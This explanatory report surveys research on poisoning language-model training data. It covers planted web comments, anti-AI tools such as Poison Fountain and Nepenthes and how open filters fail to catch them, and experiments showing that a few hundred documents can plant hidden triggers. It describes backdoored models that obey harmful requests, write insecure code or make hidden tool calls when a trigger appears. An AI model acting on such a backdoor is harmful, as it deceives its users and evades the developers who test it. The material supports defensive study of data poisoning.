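Wikipedia's volunteers undo most bad edits within hours, but many smaller websites let readers post comments and have nobody watching so closely. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an estimate of how often text posted in such comments would end up in a training corpus. Earlier researchers had studied how an attacker might tamper with known sources, or what planted text does to a model once it is in the corpus, but Graf and colleagues note that this work had not traced planted text through the extraction and filtering between the web page and the corpus.

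Their method, called HalfLife, breaks the inclusion probability into three parts:

*inclusion probability = chance that a page accepts comments × chance that a comment on it survives text extraction × chance that the page then passes the filters*

Graf and colleagues inserted comments into copies of real pages and ran the altered copies through the software that the Olmo team used to build Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites, because that could have harmed the sites or their readers.

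### From comment form to corpus

The pages came from 100 of the 100,000 files in Common Crawl's December 2025 release. The full release contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Vaughan and Nagel's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 372,883 of the sampled pages. Most of these sites require an account, but 84,429 pages, or 3.4% of the sample, appeared to let anyone post. At that rate, the whole December crawl would contain about 73 million such pages.

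To check whether a posted comment would reach a crawler, the researchers set up private test sites with WordPress, the publishing software that runs 85.2% of the pages with comment sections. In one test comment, a fictional reader of a travel blog claimed to be Llama, Meta's language model. The full comment appeared whether or not the crawler ran the page's scripts, and it remained after text extraction.

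On the copied pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived extraction. The extraction software tries to keep a page's main text and discard menus and other clutter, but it sometimes discards comments too. Of the pages whose comments survived, 5.5% then passed the filters, which is about normal for a web page. By a rough calculation from the counts Ettinger and colleagues published, about 5% of their starting pages would have reached the final mix if none had been duplicates.

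Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, or one comment in roughly 740. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The filters judge whole pages, so a comment of about 37 words under a long article has little effect on the article's score. They also don't check facts, and one comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite such comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. That makes sense if a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it.

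### What the 0.13% leaves out

The estimate is for a comment aimed at a random page, and 96.6% of random pages have no open comment form. For someone who posted only on pages with an open form, the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. A site with an open comment form may still hold comments for approval or delete them as spam, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see such protections in a saved page. The calculation also leaves out the chance that Common Crawl won't revisit the page while a new comment is still there, in which case the comment never enters the archive.

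How much harmful text gets through filtering depends heavily on which filters a developer uses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a test that ran one collection of deliberately harmful text through three open pipelines. Only 0.1% of it survived DCLM's filters, but 50.8% survived those of C4, an older corpus. The text was not comments on other people's pages, so these percentages don't apply to comments, but a comment that one developer's filters reject could easily reach another developer's corpus. Dolma 3 is an English corpus, so the 0.13% does not apply to comments in other languages.

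### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, which seem an obvious way to put text on thousands of other people's pages at once. An advertiser can buy space through an exchange without the site owner approving the wording.

They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders. The browser fills them when a person opens the page, by running a script that instantly auctions the space, but Common Crawl does not run scripts.

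The researchers then revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code.

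Advertising networks use these frames to separate advertisements from the pages that carry them, which also happens to keep the advertisements out of training data. The frames don't keep out sponsored articles or other paid material that a site publishes as part of its own page, but Graf and colleagues excluded these because the site owner chooses or approves them.

### What the comments did to small models

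To test whether such text would change a model, Graf and colleagues planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 20 short questions and answers, all favouring the same company. The idea comes from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which calls this kind of attack "belief manipulation".

Graf and colleagues chose to plant claims that one company was better partly because such claims often survive paraphrasing. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When the researchers did this to their planted pages, 65.3% of the claims came through, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of pages. Planted examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests kept their content in 70% of pages, but the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%.

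The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, with the planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how strongly each model preferred the planted company and compared the result with that of a same-sized model trained on clean text. The clean base model with 1.3 billion weights preferred that company 52.5% of the time, close to an even split. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added at the lowest and highest shares.

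| Model size (weights) | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The planted text clearly changed the base models. In the largest model, even the lowest dose moved the preference by 11 points, and a dose a hundred times larger moved it by only 19.

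Fine-tuning on clean example answers removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, only 2 to 3 points remained at any dose.

The remaining effect is small but probably real, since all the fine-tuned models trained on this text scored above their clean counterparts. The planted text in these runs was laid out as labelled dialogue, which readers seldom use in comments. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the largest base model shifted almost as much (18 points), but after fine-tuning the difference was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

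The experiment doesn't show that bigger models are safe. Its largest model took about nine hours to train and has about one twenty-fifth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model. The trend towards weaker effects after fine-tuning may continue at larger sizes, but nobody has tested this.

Graf and colleagues also stopped at fine-tuning, whereas developers usually give their chatbots preference training as well. That stage may affect brand preferences more. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) measured how strongly three openly published model families favoured the brands that chatbots tend to recommend, such as Brooks running shoes, over better-known ones such as Nike, at each stage of training. Fine-tuning mostly left this preference unchanged, but preference training then raised it by 11 to 24 points.

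In 260,000 pairs of answers from Olmo 3's preference data, the answer marked as better named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models learned a general taste from the other language models that judged the answers.

His models were not trained on planted comments, so it is unknown whether preference training would erase or enlarge the 2 or 3 points left in Graf and colleagues' models. All three model families also came from one laboratory and shared much of their training recipe. Even so, ordinary preference training shifted his models' brand choices several times more than planted text shifted those of Graf and colleagues' models, as measured after fine-tuning.

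### Ten thousand comments or a million

Graf and colleagues conclude that enough comments could get into a corpus to exceed known poisoning thresholds. The best-known threshold, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). If 0.13% of attempts succeeded, getting 250 comments into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

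However, those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50, so it would take roughly 8,000 comments to supply as much planted text as the 250 documents did. The documents also taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a different task from changing a general preference. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

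Graf and colleagues' own experiment is a better basis for an estimate. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose, 0.001%, was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. Getting that many into the corpus would take roughly 8 million attempts on random pages, at a success rate of 0.13%, or about 250,000 comments on pages with open forms.

Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 113 times as many. The number of planted comments needed to affect such a model depends on whether their total number or their share of the training data matters.

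| Training run | Comments needed in the corpus | Attempts on random pages | Comments posted on pages with open forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-weight model | 10,000 | 8 million | 250,000 |
| Olmo 3, if the number matters | 10,000 | 8 million | 250,000 |
| Olmo 3, if the share matters | 1.1 million | 900 million | 29 million |

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comments, it is no harder against a very large model than against a small one. If it depends on their share of the training data, the attacker would have to get a comment onto about 40% of all the pages with open forms in the December crawl. The experiment's highest dose would then be far out of reach, because one comment on every such page would add only about 3 million comments, or 0.0025% of Olmo 3's training tokens.

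Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples matters for hidden triggers. Graf and colleagues' results don't settle whether it also matters for preferences, because they fixed the share of planted comments and did not test the same number in training runs of different lengths. At the lowest dose, the effect on base models grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. If the larger models trained on more text, as is usual, they also saw more planted comments, which would fit the idea that the number matters. But larger models may also learn more from each example.

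There is good reason to think preferences behave differently from triggers. A trigger is a phrase that hardly ever appears in clean text, so little else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to it. Boeing and Airbus appear in many ordinary documents, and more clean text about them means more evidence against the planted preference. The planted comments' share of all text about the two companies may therefore matter more than their share of the whole corpus.

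The effect of poisoning may not change smoothly with the dose. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models continued pretraining on false statements, and their answers often flipped abruptly from right to wrong between consecutive saved versions.

Graf and colleagues warn that small languages are more exposed here too. In English, if the number matters and the results for the small model carry over, 8 million attempts would shift a base model by about 11 points, or about 2 points after fine-tuning.

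### Keeping comments out

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. The tools for removing them largely exist. The documentation for the extractor they used, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, lists an option that controls whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, another common extractor, includes comments by default but lets developers turn them off.

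Extractors also differ in what they are meant to keep. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) contrasts Trafilatura, which is designed to capture lists, tables and comments, with jusText, which focuses on full English sentences. Two developers who start from the same Common Crawl files may therefore end up with different text, because one extractor keeps a comment that the other drops. Removing all comments would also discard readers' corrections to articles and answers to each other's questions.

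A developer could also flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages fall into this group, so the developer would lose little text. However, most of these pages presumably contain nothing harmful.

The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. This works only if there is an earlier copy. Of the 2.16 billion pages in the December crawl, 783 million were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, according to Vaughan and Nagel. Honest readers also add comments between crawls, so the comparison can show which text is new but not whether it is malicious.

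Removing repeated passages would also stop the crudest campaigns, which paste one comment onto thousands of pages, but not those that reword the same claim. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier corpus whose makers searched its web pages for repeated paragraphs as well as repeated documents, and marked 19.1% of the characters for removal.

Website owners can act before crawlers arrive by requiring accounts, limiting how often visitors can post, and using moderation tools that spot repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues see an opportunity in WordPress, where better protection would cover most pages with comment sections. It would also protect every developer who collects from those pages, whereas a change to one developer's filters protects only that developer's models.

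## Crawler traps, poisoned code and the open filters many developers share

A few website owners deliberately use software to feed crawlers pages that would make bad training data. They do this because they object to AI companies taking their work, overloading their servers or building machines they consider dangerous.

These owners are a minority even among people who take action against AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Yage Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Of the 3,312 posts that proposed or seriously discussed a concrete action, only 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. Far more were about detecting AI-written text or altering artists' pictures to confuse image generators. The researchers put Nightshade, which poisons image generators through altered pictures, in the picture-altering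 group, and counting it as data poisoning would have raised the 151.

### Three tools and the people behind them

Poison Fountain is a web service that produces a new page of text or code for every request. A participating site recognises AI crawlers and passes their requests to the service, while human visitors see the normal site. Most of the text resembles technical documentation and most of the code looks ordinary, but both contain deliberate mistakes.

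Poison Fountain's members are anonymous. According to Futurism's account of an interview in The Register, one member said that the participants work for major US AI companies, a claim that rests on that one source. On its website, the group agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity and adds: "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The same member argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research showing that small amounts of malicious data can affect a model.

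Poison Fountain seems to depend on very few people. Zhang and colleagues found that its developer wrote 53.6% of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Each new version takes effect on every participating site at once, without any work by the site owners.

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a crawler trap, or tarpit. It slowly answers each request with a page of text and links to more such pages, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. A Markov chain generates the text by choosing each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The phrases sound plausible, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

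Its pseudonymous author, Aaron B, told 404 Media in *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that the program was partly an artwork, made out of rage at what the internet had become. The website carries a warning that the code is deliberately malicious. Aaron B suggests using it to hide a site's real pages among fake ones or to waste AI companies' computing power.

Gergely Nagy's program Iocaine (*iocaine 3.0.0*, 2025) stands between a website and its visitors and sends unwanted crawlers into a similar maze. The package notes present it mainly as a way to reduce the load on a server at almost no cost to the owner. They also call for wider use: "If we all do it, they won't have anything to crawl." Iocaine's pages contain titles, strings of words and links but no article, so they are poorly suited to teaching a model anything false.

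### Objections to the tools

Somebody claiming to run an AI company objected online that crawlers can easily avoid such traps. Aaron B disagreed, citing several million lines of server logs, and said this was untrue even of Google's crawler.

Better evidence comes from a fake company website that Dan Silvers built to see what crawlers would do with endless pages. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) reported that the site received a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different addresses. He attributed about 248 million of these to Alibaba's crawler, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 97 million to Tencent's and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Crawlers from Amazon, Meta and Apple each made between 30 and 42 million.

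Several closed developers collected pages from the same fake source in the same months. The logs cannot show whether any of those pages reached a training corpus. Alibaba's crawler presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so its total depends on Silvers having identified it correctly.

Other critics doubt that poisoning helps the people it is meant to help. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can manipulate models this way but finds it hard to call this resistance to the exploitation of creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of harm to other systems. Large developers clean their data extensively, while hospitals and banks may use narrower datasets with fewer checks, so the poison could do more harm in their systems than in the chatbots it was made for.

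### What the open filters measure

Developers who start from Common Crawl have to discard most of it, and several groups have published the software and rules they use to filter it. Others can copy a published filter or download the corpus it produced.

Many of the rules go back to Gopher, a language model that Google DeepMind described in 2021. Gopher-style rules measure features such as a page's length, symbols, common words and repeated phrases, and reject pages with abnormal values. The filters for C4, an older Google corpus, work mostly line by line and also reject pages containing words from a blocked list. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, combines Gopher's and C4's rules with some of its own. DCLM applies RefinedWeb's rules, which include similar tests, and then a learned quality classifier. The first Dolma corpus also used such rules on a large scale.

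A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page. To build the one for FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, Hugging Face had a large language model, Llama 3, grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a much smaller model to predict those grades, ran it over the whole corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3. DCLM trained its classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a mix of answers from chatbot training data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier scores a new page by how closely it resembles that mix, mainly from its words and short phrases, and DCLM keeps roughly the top tenth.

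These classifiers learn what helpful writing looks like. Neither can look up facts, so a confident, well-organised explanation of something false can score as highly as a true one.

The best-known open pipeline for program code is the one used for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The pipeline selects files by licence and removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files and files with odd proportions of text and symbols. It does not run the programs to see whether they work.

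| Open filter or corpus | What it mainly judges | Later reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | Length, symbols, common words, repetition | FineWeb, DCLM |
| C4 | Form of individual lines, blocked words | FineWeb |
| FineWeb | Gopher and C4 rules plus its own | FineWeb-Edu, Apertus |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Predicted educational value | Hugging Face's SmolLM models |
| DCLM | Rules, then resemblance to helpful explanations | Olmo 3's filters follow it closely |
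| StarCoder2 | Form of source files, licence, duplication | Code in Olmo 3's corpus, by way of a dataset called Stack-Edu |

Developers often add their own filtering steps. *Apertus* (2025), about the Swiss AI Initiative's open models, describes how the team took FineWeb and its multilingual sequel, FineWeb-2, and removed every site that now blocks at least one of a list of AI crawlers, even from old crawls. This would remove poisoned pages on sites that openly block crawlers, but perhaps not those on the tools' own sites. Zhang and colleagues found that Nepenthes leaves its maze open to crawlers by default. Poison Fountain returns generated text even when a crawler asks for the file that states a site's crawling rules.

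### Poisoned code and the StarCoder2 filters

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, about half text and half code. Three annotators checked a random sample of 322 for invented or misused functions, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program stored an empty value when the real value was present and tried to store the real value when it was missing. One news story reported a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

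The researchers then ran all 1,003 code documents through their reconstruction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. Of these, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering, so the filters did not separate good code from bad.

The code itself makes this less surprising. It followed the syntax, or grammar, of its programming language in 99.7% of the documents. Unresolvable references to outside software appeared in 3.0% of the documents, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a large collection of real code. The poisoned code would therefore have done at least as well as real code on a test for broken syntax or missing components.

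However, StarCoder2's code comes from repositories, the folders in which programmers publish projects on GitHub, whereas Poison Fountain gives its code to web crawlers. The poisoned code would therefore reach these filters only if somebody uploaded it to a repository. At least one tool automates such uploads, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it or measure how much poisoned code had reached GitHub.

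### Poisoned text and the web filters

The three web pipelines gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed every stage of each pipeline. Zhang and colleagues generated the Nepenthes and Iocaine pages themselves, using the tools' own software or, for Nepenthes, its original text generator.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
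| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The DCLM filter looks like the best defence because it rejects nearly everything, including 98.8% of the documents that FineWeb's makers had already accepted. It accepted nonsense pages from Nepenthes at ten times the rate of unfiltered web pages, mostly because the Nepenthes pages were all in English and most of the web is not.

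For the same reason, the fairest comparison for Poison Fountain is with English web pages, of which about 33% pass FineWeb's filters and 47% pass C4's. FineWeb's filters therefore reject Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4's reject both at about the same rate.

Most of FineWeb's rejections came from one Gopher rule about the surface form of text, so its stricter treatment has little to do with the mistakes. The same rule rejects real technical documentation even more often. Among Poison Fountain texts written as documentation, 1.6% survived FineWeb, compared with 0.3% of genuine documentation. Relaxing that rule to recover useful manuals would probably let in more poison as well.

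The learned classifiers did not do much better at recognising false content. DCLM's classifier, applied directly, rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. It also accepted 89.7% of Iocaine's output, which contains no article. In the full pipeline, earlier stages removed every Iocaine page, so none reached the classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb pages 1.14, a tiny difference on a six-point scale. Both averages are far below the 3 that a page needs to pass.

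In another case, a blogger had built his own Markov-chain trap. Of its pages in Common Crawl, 69.1% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% survived C4's. The trap's pages passed every simple rule in these pipelines, and only near-duplicate removal and DCLM's classifier rejected any of them.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that trap with their own nonsense text and varied the layout of its pages. Depending on layout alone, between 0% and 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, but some of the same changes did not affect how many passed C4's. The sample text was Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and C4's filters rejected about half the resulting pages because the discussion of sexual selection contained words on their blocklist.

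A posted comment benefits from the ordinary page around it, whereas Poison Fountain's text makes up the whole page and still often looks acceptable.

### How much reached the archive

To find out how much tool output Common Crawl had saved, Zhang and colleagues looked for addresses that Reddit users said were running such tools. They found eight and checked every page archived from them between January and June 2026. Three of the eight had produced tool output, 564 distinct documents in all.

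Nepenthes supplied 495 of these documents, the blogger's trap 55 and Poison Fountain 14. The six crawls contain around 12 billion pages, at about two billion each, so the 564 documents amount to roughly one page in 20 million. The researchers also found 4,353 generated documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out of the total because nobody on Reddit had disclosed those addresses. Including them would raise the share to about one page in 2.4 million.

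All 564 documents came from sites belonging to the tools' own developers. An independent site running Poison Fountain did not appear in Common Crawl. Another address produced its text with scripts that Common Crawl does not run, and a third blocked the AI crawlers that the tools are meant to poison. The count is a minimum, because many other sites may use these tools without anyone having mentioned them on Reddit, but it is no evidence of the mass adoption that the makers hope for.

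To see whether any of this had entered a finished corpus, the researchers checked FineWeb, which covers Common Crawl up to June 2025. Only Nepenthes was early enough to appear in it, with 53 archived pages across four crawls. They searched the FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, more than 443 million, and found one page of Nepenthes nonsense.

The two crawls held 36 archived Nepenthes pages, and FineWeb keeps about 3% of such pages according to the pipeline test, so we would expect to find about one. The page we found is reliably identified because its timestamp matched the Common Crawl record to the second. Every developer who downloaded that part of FineWeb received the same page, but one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to change a model.

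Poison Fountain's output is much harder to trace. The researchers searched their 2,000 documents for distinctive errors to look up elsewhere, but each error the annotators had confirmed appeared only once. The text that did recur was genuine material from real sources. Nobody can therefore measure the poisoned text's spread by searching a corpus for a known phrase, and participating sites pass the text on under their own addresses.

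### Shared filters and shared blind spots

If two developers use the same filter, any planted page that passes it for one will pass it for the other. Shared filters make the developers' defences less independent, much as a shared archive does for their data. Because the filters are free software, an attacker can also test a page on them before publishing it.

The CISPA results only partly support this argument, because C4 let through half of the Poison Fountain text and DCLM almost none. Differences between the open pipelines give some protection, as long as developers don't all choose the same one.

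None of the four open pipelines checks whether a page is true or whether code does what it should, so a developer who switched from one to another would still have no such check. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned data from earlier research, each with a matching clean version. The poisoned and clean versions survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and the poisoned version sometimes had the higher rate.

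OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can reply that they use their own filters, which may well be stronger. Zhang and colleagues did not test any proprietary system, and outsiders have no way to do so. Private filters at least prevent attackers from practising on the exact software. It is not known whether these filters check facts, and checking trillions of words would be expensive.

Finding such defects with language models is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues asked six models to find the defects that their human annotators had found, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the best model's agreement with them was 0.57. The models most often missed errors that required reading the whole document. All six were smaller or older than the strongest models now available, so a leading developer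 could probably do better, at a higher cost per page.

Judging a page by its source takes less work. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures, since people had announced all three of the addresses the team found in Common Crawl. A developer could block those addresses today. Relying on disclosures would miss a participating site whose owner does not disclose it.

### What the poison would do to a model

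Zhang and colleagues did not train any model on the tools' output, so the effect of Poison Fountain on a language model remains unmeasured. In the closest experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on poisoned code they designed themselves.

*Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way for owners of code to spoil it as training material while keeping the programs working. When at least 10% of the fine-tuning data was treated this way, code models performed clearly worse than models fine-tuned on clean data. For StarCoderBase, an earlier code model, treating 1% of the data cancelled most of the benefit of fine-tuning but did not make the model worse than it was before. Other poisoning methods in the comparison generally had little effect unless all the data was poisoned, and models trained on the poisoned data sometimes outperformed those trained on clean data.

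Poisoned code can also make a model write insecure code mainly when a request contains a hidden trigger. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports a fine-tuned model that did so 90.9% of the time when the trigger was present, in tests on one type of security weakness. Without the trigger, the rate was 5.8%, compared with 3.4% for the original model, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have seen little wrong.

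Poison Fountain differs from both methods in ways that probably weaken it. Only 14 of its documents are known to be in Common Crawl, far less than 1% of any large training set. Its mistakes are also scattered across subjects and programming languages, and no single false claim or trigger is repeated often enough for a model to learn it. Poison Fountain therefore supplies mostly random error, which neural networks tolerate well, as Carlini and colleagues noted.

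The tool could still have an effect if the mistakes had something in common. Thousands of programs that look careful but contain reversed logic might make a model slightly more likely to write such programs, even though no individual mistake recurs. Nobody appears to have tested this by training a matched pair of models, one with such code and one without. If the effect depends on the share of bad code in the corpus, the tool would need far more participating sites than anyone has found.

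## How few documents plant a hidden trigger

Poison Fountain scatters unrelated mistakes, but an attacker can instead use many examples to teach a model to behave in a particular way when a particular phrase appears. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the planted behaviour a backdoor. A model with a backdoor answers normally until the trigger appears in its input.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the test questions don't contain the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a small language model fine-tuned with varying numbers of poisoned examples. The model's accuracy on the normal test stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, even with enough poisoned examples for the trigger to work almost every time. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

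### Why researchers counted in percentages

Earlier researchers mostly described the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which seems natural because more clean text ought to dilute the poison. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus.

Developers also train larger models on more text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens per weight, so one with 600 million weights trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion weights on 260 billion. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the training documents, they would have to plant more than 20 times as many to affect the larger model, and growing corpora would give developers some protection.

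But larger models also learn more from each example, which might cancel out the dilution. The 0.1% experiments could not show whether it does, because their models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size.

### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published a direct test in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on the amount of text the rule of thumb prescribes. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the training data. They trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

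The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a base model, without first turning it into a chatbot.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

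Here *p* is the probability a model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

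With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold in this set-up lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The researchers did not test the numbers in between.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the size of each training run. It also shows how many such documents an attacker would need if the old figure of 0.1% were right. Olmo 3 was not part of the experiment and is included for scale.

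| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 (not tested) | up to 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

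The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes. Halfway through training, a large model has trained on far more clean text than a small one but the same amount of poisoned documents, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters.

If it does, a shared corpus becomes a more serious weakness. A few hundred documents in a corpus that many developers use could affect those with large training runs, not only those with small ones, as previously assumed.

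### A second behaviour, and a different number

Gibberish is unusually simple to learn, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-weight model from halfway through pretraining and continued training it with poisoned examples mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%.

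Again, runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the mixture. Starting from an earlier or later copy of the model also made little difference. But the poisoning rates were hundreds of times higher than in the gibberish experiment, so this test shows less about extreme dilution.

The number of poisoned examples was also different in the test with copies from different points in training. There, the attack worked reliably after four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples used for one adjustment to a model's weights. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, though the researchers found that concentrating them in a few batches makes them less effective.

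Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Across the same range of clean data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages in more than 80% of cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, and it implies that the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the clean data grows a hundredfold, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

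The training settings mattered much more. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. So "near-constant" means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data, though it still depends on the planted behaviour and on how the developer trains.

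*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result in a different setting. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the backdoor was meant to make an agent issue hidden calls to its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The researchers varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' experiments. It still shows that a high share cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

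Clean data can even help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, clean examples kept the backdoor hidden by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves but planted a reliable one once the researchers added clean examples of the same task. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, and the clean ones show the model that the trigger separates the two kinds of behaviour. A developer who judges each example separately may therefore underestimate what the whole dataset will teach the model.

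### How long the backdoor lasts

Later training can weaken a backdoor planted early in pretraining. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule. Fine-tuning on clean data erased more. In Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

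The researchers also imitated the part of post-training that teaches a chatbot to refuse bad requests. They trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers to counter the backdoor, which made the models switch to German. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples brought the rate below 30%.

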